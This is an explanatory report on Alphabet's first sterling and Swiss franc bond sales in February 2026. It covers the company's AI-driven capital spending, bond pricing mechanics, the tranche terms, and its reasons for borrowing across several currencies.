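# Alphabet's first Swiss franc and sterling bonds, February 2026

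## Why did Alphabet borrow, and how does a bond sale work?

On 9 February 2026 Alphabet, the parent company of Google, borrowed $20 billion by selling bonds in US dollars. The next day it sold £5.5 billion of bonds in sterling and CHF 3.055 billion in Swiss francs, its first bonds in either currency. A bond is a loan divided into parts that investors can trade. The buyer hands over money now, and the company pays interest until a fixed date, when it repays the amount borrowed. The sterling and franc issues together raised about $11.5 billion, and according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026) each was the largest corporate bond sale ever in its market. Alphabet does not have to repay one part of the sterling issue for 100 years.

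### The spending plan and the cash

Alphabet held $126.8 billion at the end of 2025, so it was not short of money. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report to US regulators for the quarter to June, lists $30.7 billion of this as cash and cash equivalents and $96.1 billion as marketable securities, which Alphabet could sell.

Alphabet's spending plan had changed. Less than a week before the bond sales, the company told investors that its capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets (here mostly servers and data centres), would reach as much as $185 billion in 2026, up from $91.4 billion in 2025. Operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it pays for such assets, was about $165 billion in 2025, calculated from figures in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The top of the new spending range was about $20 billion higher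 than that. Alphabet also pays roughly $10 billion a year in dividends, and it spent about $34 billion on acquisitions in the first half of 2026, mostly to buy Wiz, a cloud security company. If operating cash flow had stayed at its 2025 level, the $20 billion gap, the dividends and the acquisitions alone would have used up about half of the $126.8 billion in a single year.

Alphabet chose to borrow and keep its reserve, probably because its spending commitments run well beyond 2026. By the end of September it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, mainly for future computing equipment and energy, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. It also stopped buying back its shares, which had cost $28.3 billion in the first half of 2025.

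Another textbook reason for borrowing is that a data centre earns back its cost over many years, and long-term debt spreads the payment over a similar period. Long-term debt suits buildings better than computers, because companies replace servers and network equipment after a few years. Such machines make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, while the February dollar bonds run for 15 years on average and the sterling bonds for 31.

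We can only infer how much of the money went into AI. Alphabet says just that its 2026 bonds are for "general corporate purposes". For its June share sale, it added that those purposes included capital expenditure on AI infrastructure. The bond money is also interchangeable with Alphabet's other cash. The $31.5 billion from the February sales would have covered the $29.5 billion it paid for Wiz a month later.

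A comparison with the previous year is better evidence that the borrowing is linked to infrastructure spending. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $84.9 billion and its capital expenditure was $80.6 billion. If capital expenditure had stayed at the $39.6 billion of the first half of 2025, operating cash flow would have covered it, all the acquisitions and the dividends, though not the $22 billion that Alphabet also put into investments without a public market. Most of the gap between operating cash flow and total spending therefore came from the growth in infrastructure spending.

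That gap has widened since February. In July Alphabet raised its 2026 forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, and on 28 October it reaffirmed the higher range, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, fell below zero in the second quarter for the first time in the company's history (Fortune, 2026), and it fell further in the third. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are calculated by subtraction from Alphabet's half-year totals.

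| Quarter | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| First quarter 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

Alphabet's business is still profitable, and its operating income rose 30% in the third quarter from a year earlier. Operating cash flow fell, partly because Alphabet was building up inventory and waiting for customers to pay, but it may get that cash back later. Capital expenditure will not shrink soon, however. Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its forecast, and *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts the expected total for 2027 at $300 billion.

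Borrowing has covered much of the shortfall. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026. In August it sold another $25 billion of dollar bonds and said it would now sell bonds in the US twice a year (Dina, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*, 2026). Over the first nine months it issued $45 billion in dollars and the equivalent of $35.8 billion in other currencies. Adding the third quarter's sales to the June figure gives roughly $127 billion at the end of September, before any change in exchange rates. In November Alphabet raised about $8 billion more through its first sales in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars and a Canadian sale worth US$4.19 billion (Reuters, *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering*, 2026). That excludes a new euro sale, which opened on 2 November.

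Alphabet has also raised money by selling shares. Gerut puts the June share sale at $84.8 billion, but Alphabet had received only $49.6 billion by the end of the month and had not yet used a separate programme that allows it to sell up to $40 billion of shares over time.

Alphabet's debt is still modest for a company of its size. Even at $135 billion, it is less than the company's operations bring in over a year. Interest for the second quarter, including interest that accounting rules add to the cost of unfinished buildings, was about $1.6 billion, or 4% of operating income. The speed of the borrowing is more striking than the amount, since long-term debt more than doubled in six months.

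Alphabet's cash and marketable securities also nearly doubled in those six months, to $242.5 billion, but most of the increase was not cash, which makes the borrowing less surprising. Cash rose by $25 billion. Alphabet bought only about $10 billion more in marketable securities than it sold or let mature, so some $80 billion of the increase must have come from holdings that gained value or moved into the marketable category. Alphabet would have to sell the shares to spend such a gain on servers.

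### What the terms mean

A bond has a face value, which the company repays at the end, and a coupon, the fixed interest it pays each year as a percentage of face value. Alphabet's shortest sterling bond lasts three years and has a coupon of 4.125%. For each £100 of face value, the holder receives £4.125 a year, and £100 at the end of the third year.

Those payments never change, but the price of the bond does. The yield is the annual return that a buyer earns at a given price by holding the bond to the end. For a bond with face value F, annual coupon payment C and T years to run, price P and yield y fit together as follows:

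P = C/(1+y) + C/(1+y)² + … + (C+F)/(1+y)^T

At a price of £100 the three-year bond yields exactly its coupon, 4.125%. Suppose that investors then start to demand 5.125% on loans of this kind. The payments are fixed, so the price has to give way:

4.125/1.05125 + 4.125/1.05125² + 104.125/1.05125³ ≈ £97.28

A buyer at £97.28 gets the same coupons plus a gain of £2.72 at repayment, for a total return of 5.125% a year. When yields rise, the prices of existing bonds fall. In June, for example, Alphabet's outstanding bonds had a face value of about $99.4 billion and a market value of $94.9 billion, partly because it borrowed $9 billion in 2020 at coupons between 0.80% and 2.25%. Nobody will pay face value for bonds with those coupons today.

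The company's borrowing cost is slightly higher than the coupon because it usually receives a little less than face value after the banks take their fees. Alphabet reports an effective interest rate of 4.23% for its cheapest sterling debt. This is almost certainly the three-year bond, which would mean Alphabet received about £99.71 for each £100 it has to repay.

Investors usually compare a corporate bond's yield with a benchmark in the same currency. For dollar and sterling bonds, the benchmark is usually the yield on government debt of similar maturity, meaning US Treasury bonds or UK government bonds, known as gilts. For Swiss franc bonds, it is usually a rate from the interest-rate swap market. The difference between the two yields is called the spread and is measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Alphabet's three-year sterling bond was priced at 45 basis points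 over gilts. Its yield was near its coupon, so the matching gilt must have yielded about 3.7%. The gilt yield reflects investors' expectations about inflation and the Bank of England, and Alphabet has no influence over it. The 45 basis points are the extra yield investors receive for lending to Alphabet instead of the British government, which compensates them for the risk of default and for holding a bond that is harder to sell quickly.

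A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default, on a scale from AAA, the highest, to D, for a borrower already in default. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so a rating affects who can buy a bond as well as the interest rate they demand. Alphabet's bonds are senior, so in a bankruptcy their holders would be paid before shareholders and any junior lenders. They are also unsecured, which means holders have no claim on a specific asset such as a data centre.

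Large borrowers usually divide a bond sale into tranches, each with its own maturity and coupon, because a bank that wants its money back in three years will not buy the same bond as a pension fund with obligations decades away.

### From announcement to settlement

A bond sale like this can be over within a day. The company first hires banks to run it. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan arranged both the sterling and the franc issue, with other banks in each market. On the morning of the sale, the banks announce the currency, the maturities and the initial price guidance, which is the spread at which they propose to sell each tranche. They deliberately start with a wide spread because the higher yield attracts investors.

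Fund managers then send bids to the banks, which collect them in an order book. Each bid states an amount and may also state a minimum spread, such as £50 million at a spread of at least 50 basis points. As the book fills, the banks publish new guidance with a narrower spread, and some investors drop out or cut their bids. If enough bids remain, the banks may narrow the spread once more. They then fix the final spread and the size of each tranche.

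Alphabet's November bond sales in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars show the size of these steps. The Chinese finance site 金融界, in *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)首次发行港元及新加坡元债券 筹资近40亿美元拓宽AI融资渠道* (2026), reported that the final spreads were 25 to 30 basis points below the first guidance on the Hong Kong dollar tranches and 20 to 25 below on the Singapore dollar tranches. On HK$16 billion of debt, 25 to 30 basis points come to HK$40–48 million a year. That is not necessarily all a saving, because nobody knows how much of the opening spread the banks expected Alphabet to pay.

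Next, the banks and the company allocate the bonds. When bids exceed the bonds on offer, they do not have to treat all investors alike, and they tend to favour those likely to keep the bonds over those who plan to sell within days. Once the final spread is set, the banks add it to the benchmark yield at that moment to fix the bonds' yield, coupon and price. The sale usually settles within about a week, when the investors receive their bonds and the company receives its money.

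### Why the order book overstates demand

News reports on a bond sale nearly always give the size of the order book, which is often very large. Investors bid for close to ten times the £1 billion of 100-year bonds that Alphabet offered in February, but they may not have wanted to own that much.

Investors inflate their orders because they expect to receive only part of what they ask for. A fund manager who wants $50 million of a bond, and expects to receive a fifth of any order, will ask for $250 million. Placing the order costs nothing, and the manager can usually withdraw it until the final terms are out. Take an invented case in which investors truly want $30 billion of a $25 billion issue. If they all bid honestly, the book (the total of all orders) is $30 billion, and each investor gets 83% of their order. If they all quadruple their bids, the book grows to $120 billion and each investor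 gets 21% of their order, which is the same amount of bonds as before. But anyone who bids honestly while the others inflate gets far less. As long as real demand is even slightly above supply, there is no natural point at which the padding stops. Investors limit it because they fear receiving the whole amount if others pull out, and because the banks remember past orders and know roughly how much a given fund can afford.

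Some bids also come from hedge funds that hope for a quick profit when trading opens and withdraw if the spread gets too tight. A peak figure from the middle of the day therefore includes bidders who later withdrew. The Hong Kong dollar book, at more than HK$32.5 billion or about twice the issue, is a more useful figure than most because it dates from when the final guidance was published and most of the tightening was already known.

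A large order book gives the banks room to narrow the spread, and if investors keep their orders in as it narrows, the book contains real buyers. But a large book is little evidence that the borrower got a good price. In August, Alphabet drew about $115 billion of orders for its $25 billion of dollar bonds, nearly five times the amount on sale, and still paid higher yields than before.

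## What exactly did Alphabet sell in sterling and Swiss francs?

Alphabet sold ten bonds on 10 February, five in each currency. The legal documents call them "senior notes", which in practice means the same thing. The sizes and coupons below come from Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026), an announcement by Alphabet's US lawyers. The last column is the size multiplied by the coupon.

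| Currency | Size (millions) | Coupon | Year of repayment | Interest per year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling | £750 | 4.125% | 2029 | £30.9 |
| Sterling | £1,250 | 4.625% | 2032 | £57.8 |
| Sterling | £1,250 | 5.500% | 2041 | £68.8 |
| Sterling | £1,250 | 5.875% | 2058 | £73.4 |
| Sterling | £1,000 | 6.125% | 2126 | £61.3 |
| Swiss francs | CHF 905 | 0.4270% | 2029 | CHF 3.9 |
| Swiss francs | CHF 700 | 0.8900% | 2032 | CHF 6.2 |
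| Swiss francs | CHF 575 | 1.2525% | 2036 | CHF 7.2 |
| Swiss francs | CHF 455 | 1.5823% | 2041 | CHF 7.2 |
| Swiss francs | CHF 420 | 1.8675% | 2051 | CHF 7.8 |

Alphabet pays about £292 million a year in interest on the sterling bonds, an average coupon of 5.3%, and about CHF 32 million on the franc bonds, an average of just under 1.1%. The franc coupons are lower mostly because Swiss interest rates are far below British ones. That difference alone does not make borrowing in francs cheaper for a company that needs dollars.

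The franc bonds also have much shorter terms than the sterling bonds. Alphabet has to repay more than half of the franc money by 2032, and the average franc bond runs for about ten years. About 41% of the sterling money is due in 2058 or later. Alphabet may add to any of the five sterling bonds later, on the same terms, without asking the existing holders.

### The total in dollars

Bloomberg converted the £5.5 billion of sterling bonds to $7.5 billion. Swissinfo's *Swiss Bond Market Eyes Blowout Sales Boosted by Alphabet’s Debut* (2026) gives $3.95 billion for the franc bonds, bringing the total to about $11.5 billion.

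Other reported totals are "over $11 billion" and $12 billion. The first comes from Bloomberg's *Alphabet Seeks $11 Billion From Pound, Swiss Franc Bond Sales*, published before the banks had set the final terms, when the franc sale had only a minimum size of CHF 2.75 billion ($3.6 billion). The second probably comes from rounding. Bloomberg's headline total for all three currencies was "almost $32 billion", and subtracting the $20 billion sale of dollar bonds leaves almost $12 billion. The unrounded total was closer to $31.5 billion.

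Alphabet owes this debt in pounds and francs, so the dollar value of the debt changes with exchange rates. If the pound rose by 10% against the dollar, Alphabet would owe about $750 million more in dollar terms on the sterling bonds.

### From a gilt yield to a price

The 2032 sterling bond shows how the banks arrive at a price. According to the term sheet that Alphabet filed with the US regulator, the matching gilt yielded 4.062% when the banks set the terms. The spread was 55 basis points, so the bond's yield was:

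4.062% + 0.55% = 4.612%

This is not yet comparable with the coupon. Gilts pay interest twice a year, and traders quote their yields on that basis, so 4.612% means 2.306% every six months. Alphabet's sterling bonds pay once a year. An investor who earns 2.306% after six months and reinvests it at the same rate ends the year with slightly more than 4.612%:

(1 + 0.04612/2)² − 1 ≈ 4.665%

The coupon is 4.625%, which is 0.04 percentage points too low. Over six years the holder of £100 of the bond therefore misses about 24p of interest. In today's money that is about 21p, and the price has to fall by that much to make up for it. The formula from the previous section gives the same answer, if the bond runs for exactly six years:

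4.625/1.04665 + 4.625/1.04665² + … + 104.625/1.04665⁶ ≈ £99.79

The small discount arises because sterling coupons are set in round steps. All five are multiples of an eighth of a percentage point, while the yield depends on where gilts trade at the moment of pricing. A price slightly below face value makes up the difference between the coupon and the yield.

The spread was 120 basis points on the 100-year bond and 45 on the three-year bond. Bloomberg gives the 120 as a spread over 10-year gilts, which is almost certainly a mistake, because the natural benchmark for such a long bond is one of the longest gilts.

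The franc coupons of 0.4270%, 1.2525% and 1.5823% look odd by comparison. This suggests that the Swiss banks rounded the price instead of the coupon, setting the coupon equal to the yield so that each bond sold at exactly face value. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia did this in the same month. Its five-year franc bond had a coupon of 0.3675% and a price of 100%, according to the terms on the Swiss finance site cash.ch. If Alphabet's banks followed the same practice, the coupons in the table are also the yields at which investors bought.

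A franc spread over swaps is not directly comparable with a sterling spread over gilts, because the benchmarks differ. The German bond's spread, for example, was 14 basis points over the swap rate but 28.9 over Swiss government bonds.

### Who could buy them

The two issues took different legal forms. Alphabet registered the sterling bonds with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Registration allows a company to sell securities to the American public and makes it legally liable for what its prospectus says. Alphabet had filed a general registration for future sales in April 2025, so it needed only a supplement with the details of the sterling bonds.

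That document, Alphabet's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2026), describes a bond for professional investors in Britain, governed by New York law. Alphabet planned to list it on Nasdaq's bond exchange. The smallest holding is £100,000. Alphabet did not publish a British prospectus, and it excluded retail investors in the UK and the European Economic Area.

Alphabet offered the franc bonds to the public in Switzerland and placed them privately in some other countries. It did not register them with the SEC, relying instead on Regulation S, which exempts sales made outside the United States. Alphabet could not offer the franc bonds to investors in the US or the sterling bonds to the Swiss public.

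A private saver could also afford the franc bonds. *Alphabet Inc. SF-Notes 2026(26/36) Chart*, a German price page from onvista, lists the 2036 bond in units of CHF 5,000, or about $6,500. The smallest sterling holding costs about $136,000. The other four franc bonds probably have the same unit, since the Swiss bank Julius Baer calls CHF 5,000 the Swiss standard.

According to SIX Swiss Exchange's *Fixed Income Market Report* (2026), the exchange in Zurich listed the 2036 bond on 27 February. In July, investors traded only CHF 0.9 billion of franc bonds on the exchange's public order book and CHF 9.6 billion away from it. Alphabet's 2036 bond was the third most traded on the book that month, with turnover of just CHF 6.6 million. A listing matters less for trading on the exchange than for making a bond available to funds that may hold only listed securities.

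Alphabet was due to receive the money from the sterling sale on 13 February, three London business days after pricing, and from the franc sale around 3 March. Neither sale depended on the other or on the dollar sale, so a failure in one would not have cancelled the others.

Buyers paid for the sterling bonds in pounds, and Alphabet has to pay them in pounds. However, it may pay in dollars without defaulting if it cannot obtain sterling because of exchange controls or other events beyond its control, or if public institutions and international banks no longer use sterling to settle transactions. This is a remote possibility for a bond due in 2029, but it is harder to rule out over the century before the 2126 bond is due.

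### Early repayment

Alphabet can repay any of the sterling bonds early, but for most of their term it would have to pay a price that removes nearly all the benefit of doing so.

To calculate the make-whole price, Alphabet converts each remaining payment of interest and principal on the bond to its value today, using the current yield on a comparable gilt plus a small margin fixed in advance, and adds up the results. It then pays that total or the bond's face value, whichever is higher, plus any interest that has built up since the last coupon.

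Suppose, with invented figures, that the 5.5% bond due in 2041 has ten years left, gilts yield 3% and the margin is 15 basis points. The discount rate is then 3.15%, and the make-whole price is about £119.89 for each £100 of face value. If investors now want 3.8% to lend to Alphabet for ten years, the bond's market value is only £113.93. Alphabet could borrow at 3.8% to replace the bond, but it would lose money because it would pay its old lenders about £6 more than their bond was worth.

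This is because the formula discounts future payments at a rate close to what the British government pays. That rate is lower than what Alphabet pays, which makes the payments worth more under the formula than in the market. Alphabet would therefore use the make-whole option only if it had some other reason to retire the debt. If yields had risen instead, the formula would give less than £100, and Alphabet would have to pay face value for a bond it could buy for less in the market.

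Each sterling bond has a par call date a few months before maturity. From that date, Alphabet can repay the bond at face value plus accrued interest, with no make-whole calculation. This lets the company replace the bond when market conditions suit it instead of waiting until maturity. Holders give up very little because only a few months of interest remain.

The tax call could cost bondholders more. Alphabet has promised that if the United States taxes foreign holders' interest, it will in most cases pay extra so that they still receive the full amount. If a change in US tax law would force it to pay extra, Alphabet may instead repay the whole bond at face value on 10 to 60 days' notice. In the invented example, holders would receive £100 for a bond worth £113.93.

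Tax law could change during the life of a 100-year bond. Alphabet also told buyers that no US statute, ruling or court decision directly addresses whether securities like this one count as debt for tax purposes, though it concluded that they should.

### The banks and their fees

Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan worked on both issues. Barclays, HSBC and NatWest joined them on the sterling issue, and BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank joined them on the franc issue. BNP Paribas represented the franc group, and Schellenberg Wittmer (2026), the group's Swiss law firm, lists all five of its banks as joint lead managers.

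The banks underwrote the sterling bonds, meaning they agreed to buy them from Alphabet and resell them to investors. Each bank was responsible only for its own share, but if the group bought any of the bonds, it had to buy all of them. The risk was small because investors had ordered all the bonds before the banks committed to buy them.

Goldman Sachs was also allowed, but not required, to support the price after the sale. A bank in this role can sell investors more bonds than the company is issuing and then buy the excess back in the market. If the price is weak, those purchases help to hold it up. Goldman had to stop any such support no later than 30 days after the issue.

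The banks' fee on the sterling bonds rose with maturity, from 0.15% of face value (about £1.1 million) on the three-year bond to 0.70% (£7 million) on the 100-year bond. One likely reason is that long bonds lose more value than short ones when yields rise, so a bank left holding them for even a few hours takes a bigger risk.

Selling the 100-year bond cost Alphabet 0.70%, compared with 0.15% for the three-year bond. Spread over the life of each bond, however, the 100-year bond's selling cost adds slightly less to Alphabet's annual borrowing cost, about four basis points compared with five.

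Adding the banks' 15p fee to the roughly £99.71 that Alphabet received for each £100 of the three-year bond suggests that investors paid about £99.86, just under face value, as they did for the 2032 bond.

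## Why did Alphabet not raise all the money in dollars?

Alphabet could probably have borrowed all $31.5 billion in dollars. On 9 February investors ordered more than $100 billion of its dollar bonds, and it sold them $20 billion. It seems to have turned to sterling and francs the next day mainly because it expected to borrow many more times, and selling more dollar bonds in February would have left fewer willing buyers for its next dollar sale. Lower borrowing costs and British pension funds' demand for very long bonds may also have played a part.

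### Why each extra dollar bond costs more

Many large investors cap how much they lend to any one company to limit the damage if it defaults. Randy Vogel, head of fixed income at the US investment firm Wilmington Trust, mentions these caps in Marketplace's *Why big tech is raising money in euros* (2026) as one reason technology companies borrow abroad.

A fund that owns $10 billion of bonds might be allowed to put at most 2% of that, or $200 million, into one borrower. If it already holds $180 million of Alphabet's debt, it can buy only $20 million of the next issue, however good the terms. Alphabet then has to offer a higher yield to sell the rest to funds that have room but did not want the bonds at the old price. Managers without a formal cap also limit their purchases, because the more Alphabet debt they own, the more they would lose if the company got into trouble.

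Alphabet has to pay the higher yield on the whole issue, including the bonds it could have sold for less. This makes the last part of a large sale surprisingly expensive. Say that Alphabet can sell either $20 billion of bonds at 4.8% or $31.5 billion at 4.9%. The 4.8% is close to the actual average coupon in February, and the increase is invented. Annual interest is $960 million in the first case and about $1,544 million in the second, so the rate on the additional $11.5 billion is:

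(31.5 × 4.9% − 20 × 4.8%) / 11.5 ≈ 5.07%

More generally, if y(Q) is the yield at which a company can sell an amount Q of bonds, the cost of borrowing slightly more is:

y(Q) + Q × y′(Q)

Here y′(Q) is the rate at which the yield rises as the company sells more bonds. The second term is almost negligible for a company that sells $300 million of bonds, but it matters for one that sells $30 billion.

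In this example, Alphabet would save money by raising the $11.5 billion in another currency at the equivalent of 5.0% in dollars. That rate is higher than the 4.9% it would pay on a single large dollar issue, but its total interest would be $1,535 million a year, about $9 million less. A foreign-currency bond can therefore be worth selling even if it looks slightly more expensive than a dollar bond.

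This works only if the foreign bonds reach different lenders. If the same funds would have bought Alphabet's debt in either currency, a sterling sale would count toward the same caps and save Alphabet nothing.

### Do different investors buy in different currencies?

Economists call a market segmented when investors in one part of it do not readily move to another. Some investors, such as pension funds that want only long bonds, have a "preferred habitat".

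Vayanos and Vila (2021), in *A preferred-habitat model of the term structure of interest rates*, explain bond yields by the interaction between investors who each want a specific maturity and arbitrageurs, traders who buy maturities that look cheap and sell those that look expensive. If arbitrageurs did not mind risk, they would trade until these differences disappeared, and a surge of demand for one maturity would not change yields. In the model they do mind risk, so they stop earlier and demand affects yields.

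Even in this model, the markets for different maturities are only weakly separated. In its simplest version, where the short-term interest rate is the only source of risk, a change in demand has the same relative effect on yields across maturities, whichever maturity the change starts at. The model also deals with maturities rather than currencies, so it applies to Alphabet's choice only by analogy. In that analogy, the arbitrageurs are investors who buy a bond in one currency and exchange its payments into another.

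More direct evidence on currencies comes from *International Currencies and Capital Allocation* (Maggiori, Neiman and Schreger, 2018), which studied the holdings of investment funds around the world, $32 trillion in all by 2017. When the same company had issued bonds in different currencies, investors held disproportionately more of the bonds in their own currency. Comparing bonds from the same company largely rules out the borrower's credit risk as an explanation. The bias is so strong that a country's investors typically own most of the bonds in its currency, even when the borrower is foreign.

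More recently, *GCAP Public Security-Level Data on U.S. Fund Holdings* (Cavani, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) repeated the analysis with US funds' regulatory filings and found the same preference for dollar bonds over otherwise similar foreign ones. US funds were therefore unlikely to be important buyers of the sterling bonds even if they had room for more Alphabet debt, so Alphabet probably reached new lenders in London.

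But the dollar is the big exception in the 2018 study. Foreign investors hold large amounts of dollar bonds, and US companies that borrow only in dollars sell their debt about as easily abroad as at home. The dollar's share of corporate debt held across borders rose from 41% in 2005 to 63% after the financial crisis. So a US company has less need than companies from other countries to borrow in a foreign currency to find foreign lenders, and some British and Swiss funds presumably already owned Alphabet's dollar bonds.

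Maggiori and colleagues also had data on who owned the bonds but not on prices, so their results do not show how much a company saves by borrowing abroad. They looked at investment funds, while pension funds and insurers are important buyers of long sterling bonds.

The study also found that only a few large companies in each country borrow in foreign currencies. One possible reason is the fixed cost of entering a new market, which includes legal documents, new banks and meetings with investors who have never lent to the company. Those costs are trivial on a £5.5 billion sale, but a company borrowing £100 million might not recover them.

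### The dollar sale of 9 February

Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) lists seven tranches of dollar bonds. The shortest is $2.5 billion due in 2029, with a 3.7% coupon, and the longest is $1.75 billion due in 2066, with a 5.75% coupon. The two largest are $4.25 billion due in 2036 and $4 billion due in 2056.

Alphabet had been expected to raise $15 billion. Orders peaked at $103 billion, according to Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for latest AI megabond deal* (2026), and the company sold $20 billion of bonds. Euronews (2026) reported that the banks first offered the 40-year bonds at about 120 basis points over US Treasury bonds and looked set to reduce that to around 95, while the three-year bonds paid only 27 basis points over Treasuries.

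Alphabet clearly had enough dollar lenders that day. Peak order books are heavily inflated, but even if only 31% of those orders were real, they would have covered the full $31.5 billion. Raising it all in dollars would have meant a somewhat wider spread, because the banks would have had to keep more of the investors who dropped out as the spread narrowed.

Alphabet must have planned to borrow in all three currencies before it saw the dollar orders. Cleary Gottlieb's announcement, dated the day of the dollar sale, already mentions possible sterling and franc bonds, and a public offering in Switzerland takes more than a day to prepare. A disappointing dollar sale was therefore not the reason Alphabet turned to other currencies.

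### Keeping dollar bonds scarce

Alphabet has said little about why it borrowed in other currencies. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in July that the company's debt had grown from roughly $16 billion to about $100 billion in 12 months, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet Raises $3.9B in First Australian Bond Sale as AI Spending Surges* (2026), but that doesn't explain the choice of currencies. In May the company declined to discuss its financing plans with Bloomberg. The explanations come from its bankers and from investors.

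Bankers explain the choice as a way to protect the price of Alphabet's later dollar bonds. John Servidea of JPMorgan says in Bloomberg's *AI Bond Binge Overwhelms Wall Street, Pushes Alphabet Abroad* that a mix of currencies helps to maintain "scarcity value in the US market". Teddy Hodgson of Morgan Stanley says in the same article that none of the big technology companies had "exhausted the US market". But he worried that a company borrowing only in dollars might saturate it and then find that its rivals had already built a base of lenders elsewhere.

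Both banks have an interest in this argument, since JPMorgan earned fees on Alphabet's sterling and franc bonds and Morgan Stanley helped lead its yen sale in May. But investors, who earn no such fees, describe the situation similarly. Andrea Seminara, chief executive of the London hedge fund Redhedge, told Bloomberg in February that the companies were "testing everything, all the available pockets and appetite" because they needed to borrow more. Stuart Chilvers, a fund manager at Rathbones, said in May that investors always worry about whether another deal is "around the corner".

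An investor who expects Alphabet to sell another $20 billion of dollar bonds in two months may wait, or may ask for a higher yield now, because the new bonds could push down the price of those sold now. If Alphabet can persuade investors that its next dollar sale is a long way off, it can pay less interest on this one.

Investors had reason to expect more bond sales. In February Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, would borrow $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025. In June the bank forecast more than $570 billion of AI-related debt issuance worldwide for the year, according to Austin Globe's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. The June figure is a broader measure, so it is not directly comparable with the February forecast. BNP Paribas expected $250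 billion, according to Euronext's *Banks get creative and look further afield*, but counted only hyperscalers' investment-grade bonds, which have relatively high credit ratings.

The companies had sold about $194 billion of bonds by the end of July, nearly 80% more than a year earlier, according to Dina. At that pace they would sell about $330 billion for the year, well above BNP Paribas's figure but below Morgan Stanley's first one, which may include other kinds of borrowing.

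A typical manager of a sterling fund had much more room for a technology company's debt than a typical manager in New York. By May, technology companies accounted for nearly 40% of the year's US high-grade bond sales outside the financial industry, according to a Barclays analysis cited by Bloomberg. They made up less than 5% of the main euro, sterling and franc corporate bond indexes. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the US figure covers only new bonds and the indexes also include old ones.

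Oracle, a software company that also runs data centres, responded to the same worry by borrowing less than it could have. Shortly before Alphabet's February sales, it drew peak orders of $129 billion for its bonds but capped the deal at $25 billion to limit the supply. Alphabet sold somewhat fewer dollar bonds than Oracle and raised another $11.5 billion outside the dollar market. A cap helps only while the company can do without the extra money, and by early November Oracle was raising another $10 billion, according to Vogel.

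### What Alphabet did next

Alphabet kept borrowing in other currencies after the February sales, so they were not a one-off experiment. The table shows its euro sales since 2025 and the other large bond sales that followed. Dollar values are as reported at the time, except those for Hong Kong and Singapore, which are approximate. The last column shows reported orders divided by the amount sold. It omits this ratio where no figure is available for the whole sale or where the figure appears in a later section.

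| Month | Amount sold | US$ billions | Orders ÷ amount sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | €6.75 billion | – | – |
| November 2025 | $17.5 billion | 17.5 | – |
| November 2025 | €6.5 billion | 7.7 | – |
| February 2026 | $20 billion | 20.0 | 5.2 |
| February 2026 | £5.5 billion | 7.5 | – |
| February 2026 | CHF 3.055 billion | 3.95 | – |
| May 2026 | €9 billion | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| May 2026 | C$8.5 billion | 6.2 | 2.4 |
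| May 2026 | ¥576.5 billion | 3.6 | – |
| August 2026 | $25 billion | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| August 2026 | A$5.5 billion | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| November 2026 | €6 billion | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| November 2026 | HK$16 billion | about 2 | 2.0 |
| November 2026 | Singapore dollars | about 2 | – |
| November 2026 | C$6 billion | 4.2 | – |

Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* gives the first euro figure, and Invezz's *Google parent Alphabet completes record breaking yen bond issuance* (2026) gives the yen figure. The orders for the latest euro sale come from Kitson's *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (2026). The Hong Kong ratio uses the order book of more than HK$32.5 billion that 金融界 reported for the time of the final guidance, not the smaller book from earlier that day.

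Alphabet issued $80.8 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, of which $35.8 billion, or 44%, was in foreign currencies. The share in February was 36%. All the November sales were in foreign currencies, bringing the share for the year to about 53%.

Alphabet also spaced out its dollar bond sales, holding them in February and August and borrowing in euros, Canadian dollars and yen in between. In August it told investors that it planned to borrow in the US market twice a year. That plan fits the scarcity argument well, because a buyer in August could expect no new dollar bonds from Alphabet until early 2027. But the plan is not binding, and some investors may have taken it mainly as a warning that large dollar sales were now routine.

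Although Alphabet drew about $115 billion of orders for its dollar bonds on 6 August, it went to Australia 13 days later to raise less than $4 billion. It was not simply looking for low coupons there, since it agreed to pay 6.9% on the 20-year tranche, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Alphabet raises $3.9 billion in inaugural Australian dollar bond* (2026). Its 20-year dollar bond from February pays 5.5%, though the two coupons are not directly comparable because of the cost of exchanging the currencies.

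Both dollar sales drew more orders relative to the amount on offer than any of the foreign sales with a figure in the table. Some of that difference is probably due to inflated orders, and the dollar figures are peaks, while some of the others date from later in the day. But it is hard to conclude from these figures that Alphabet borrowed abroad because demand was greater there.

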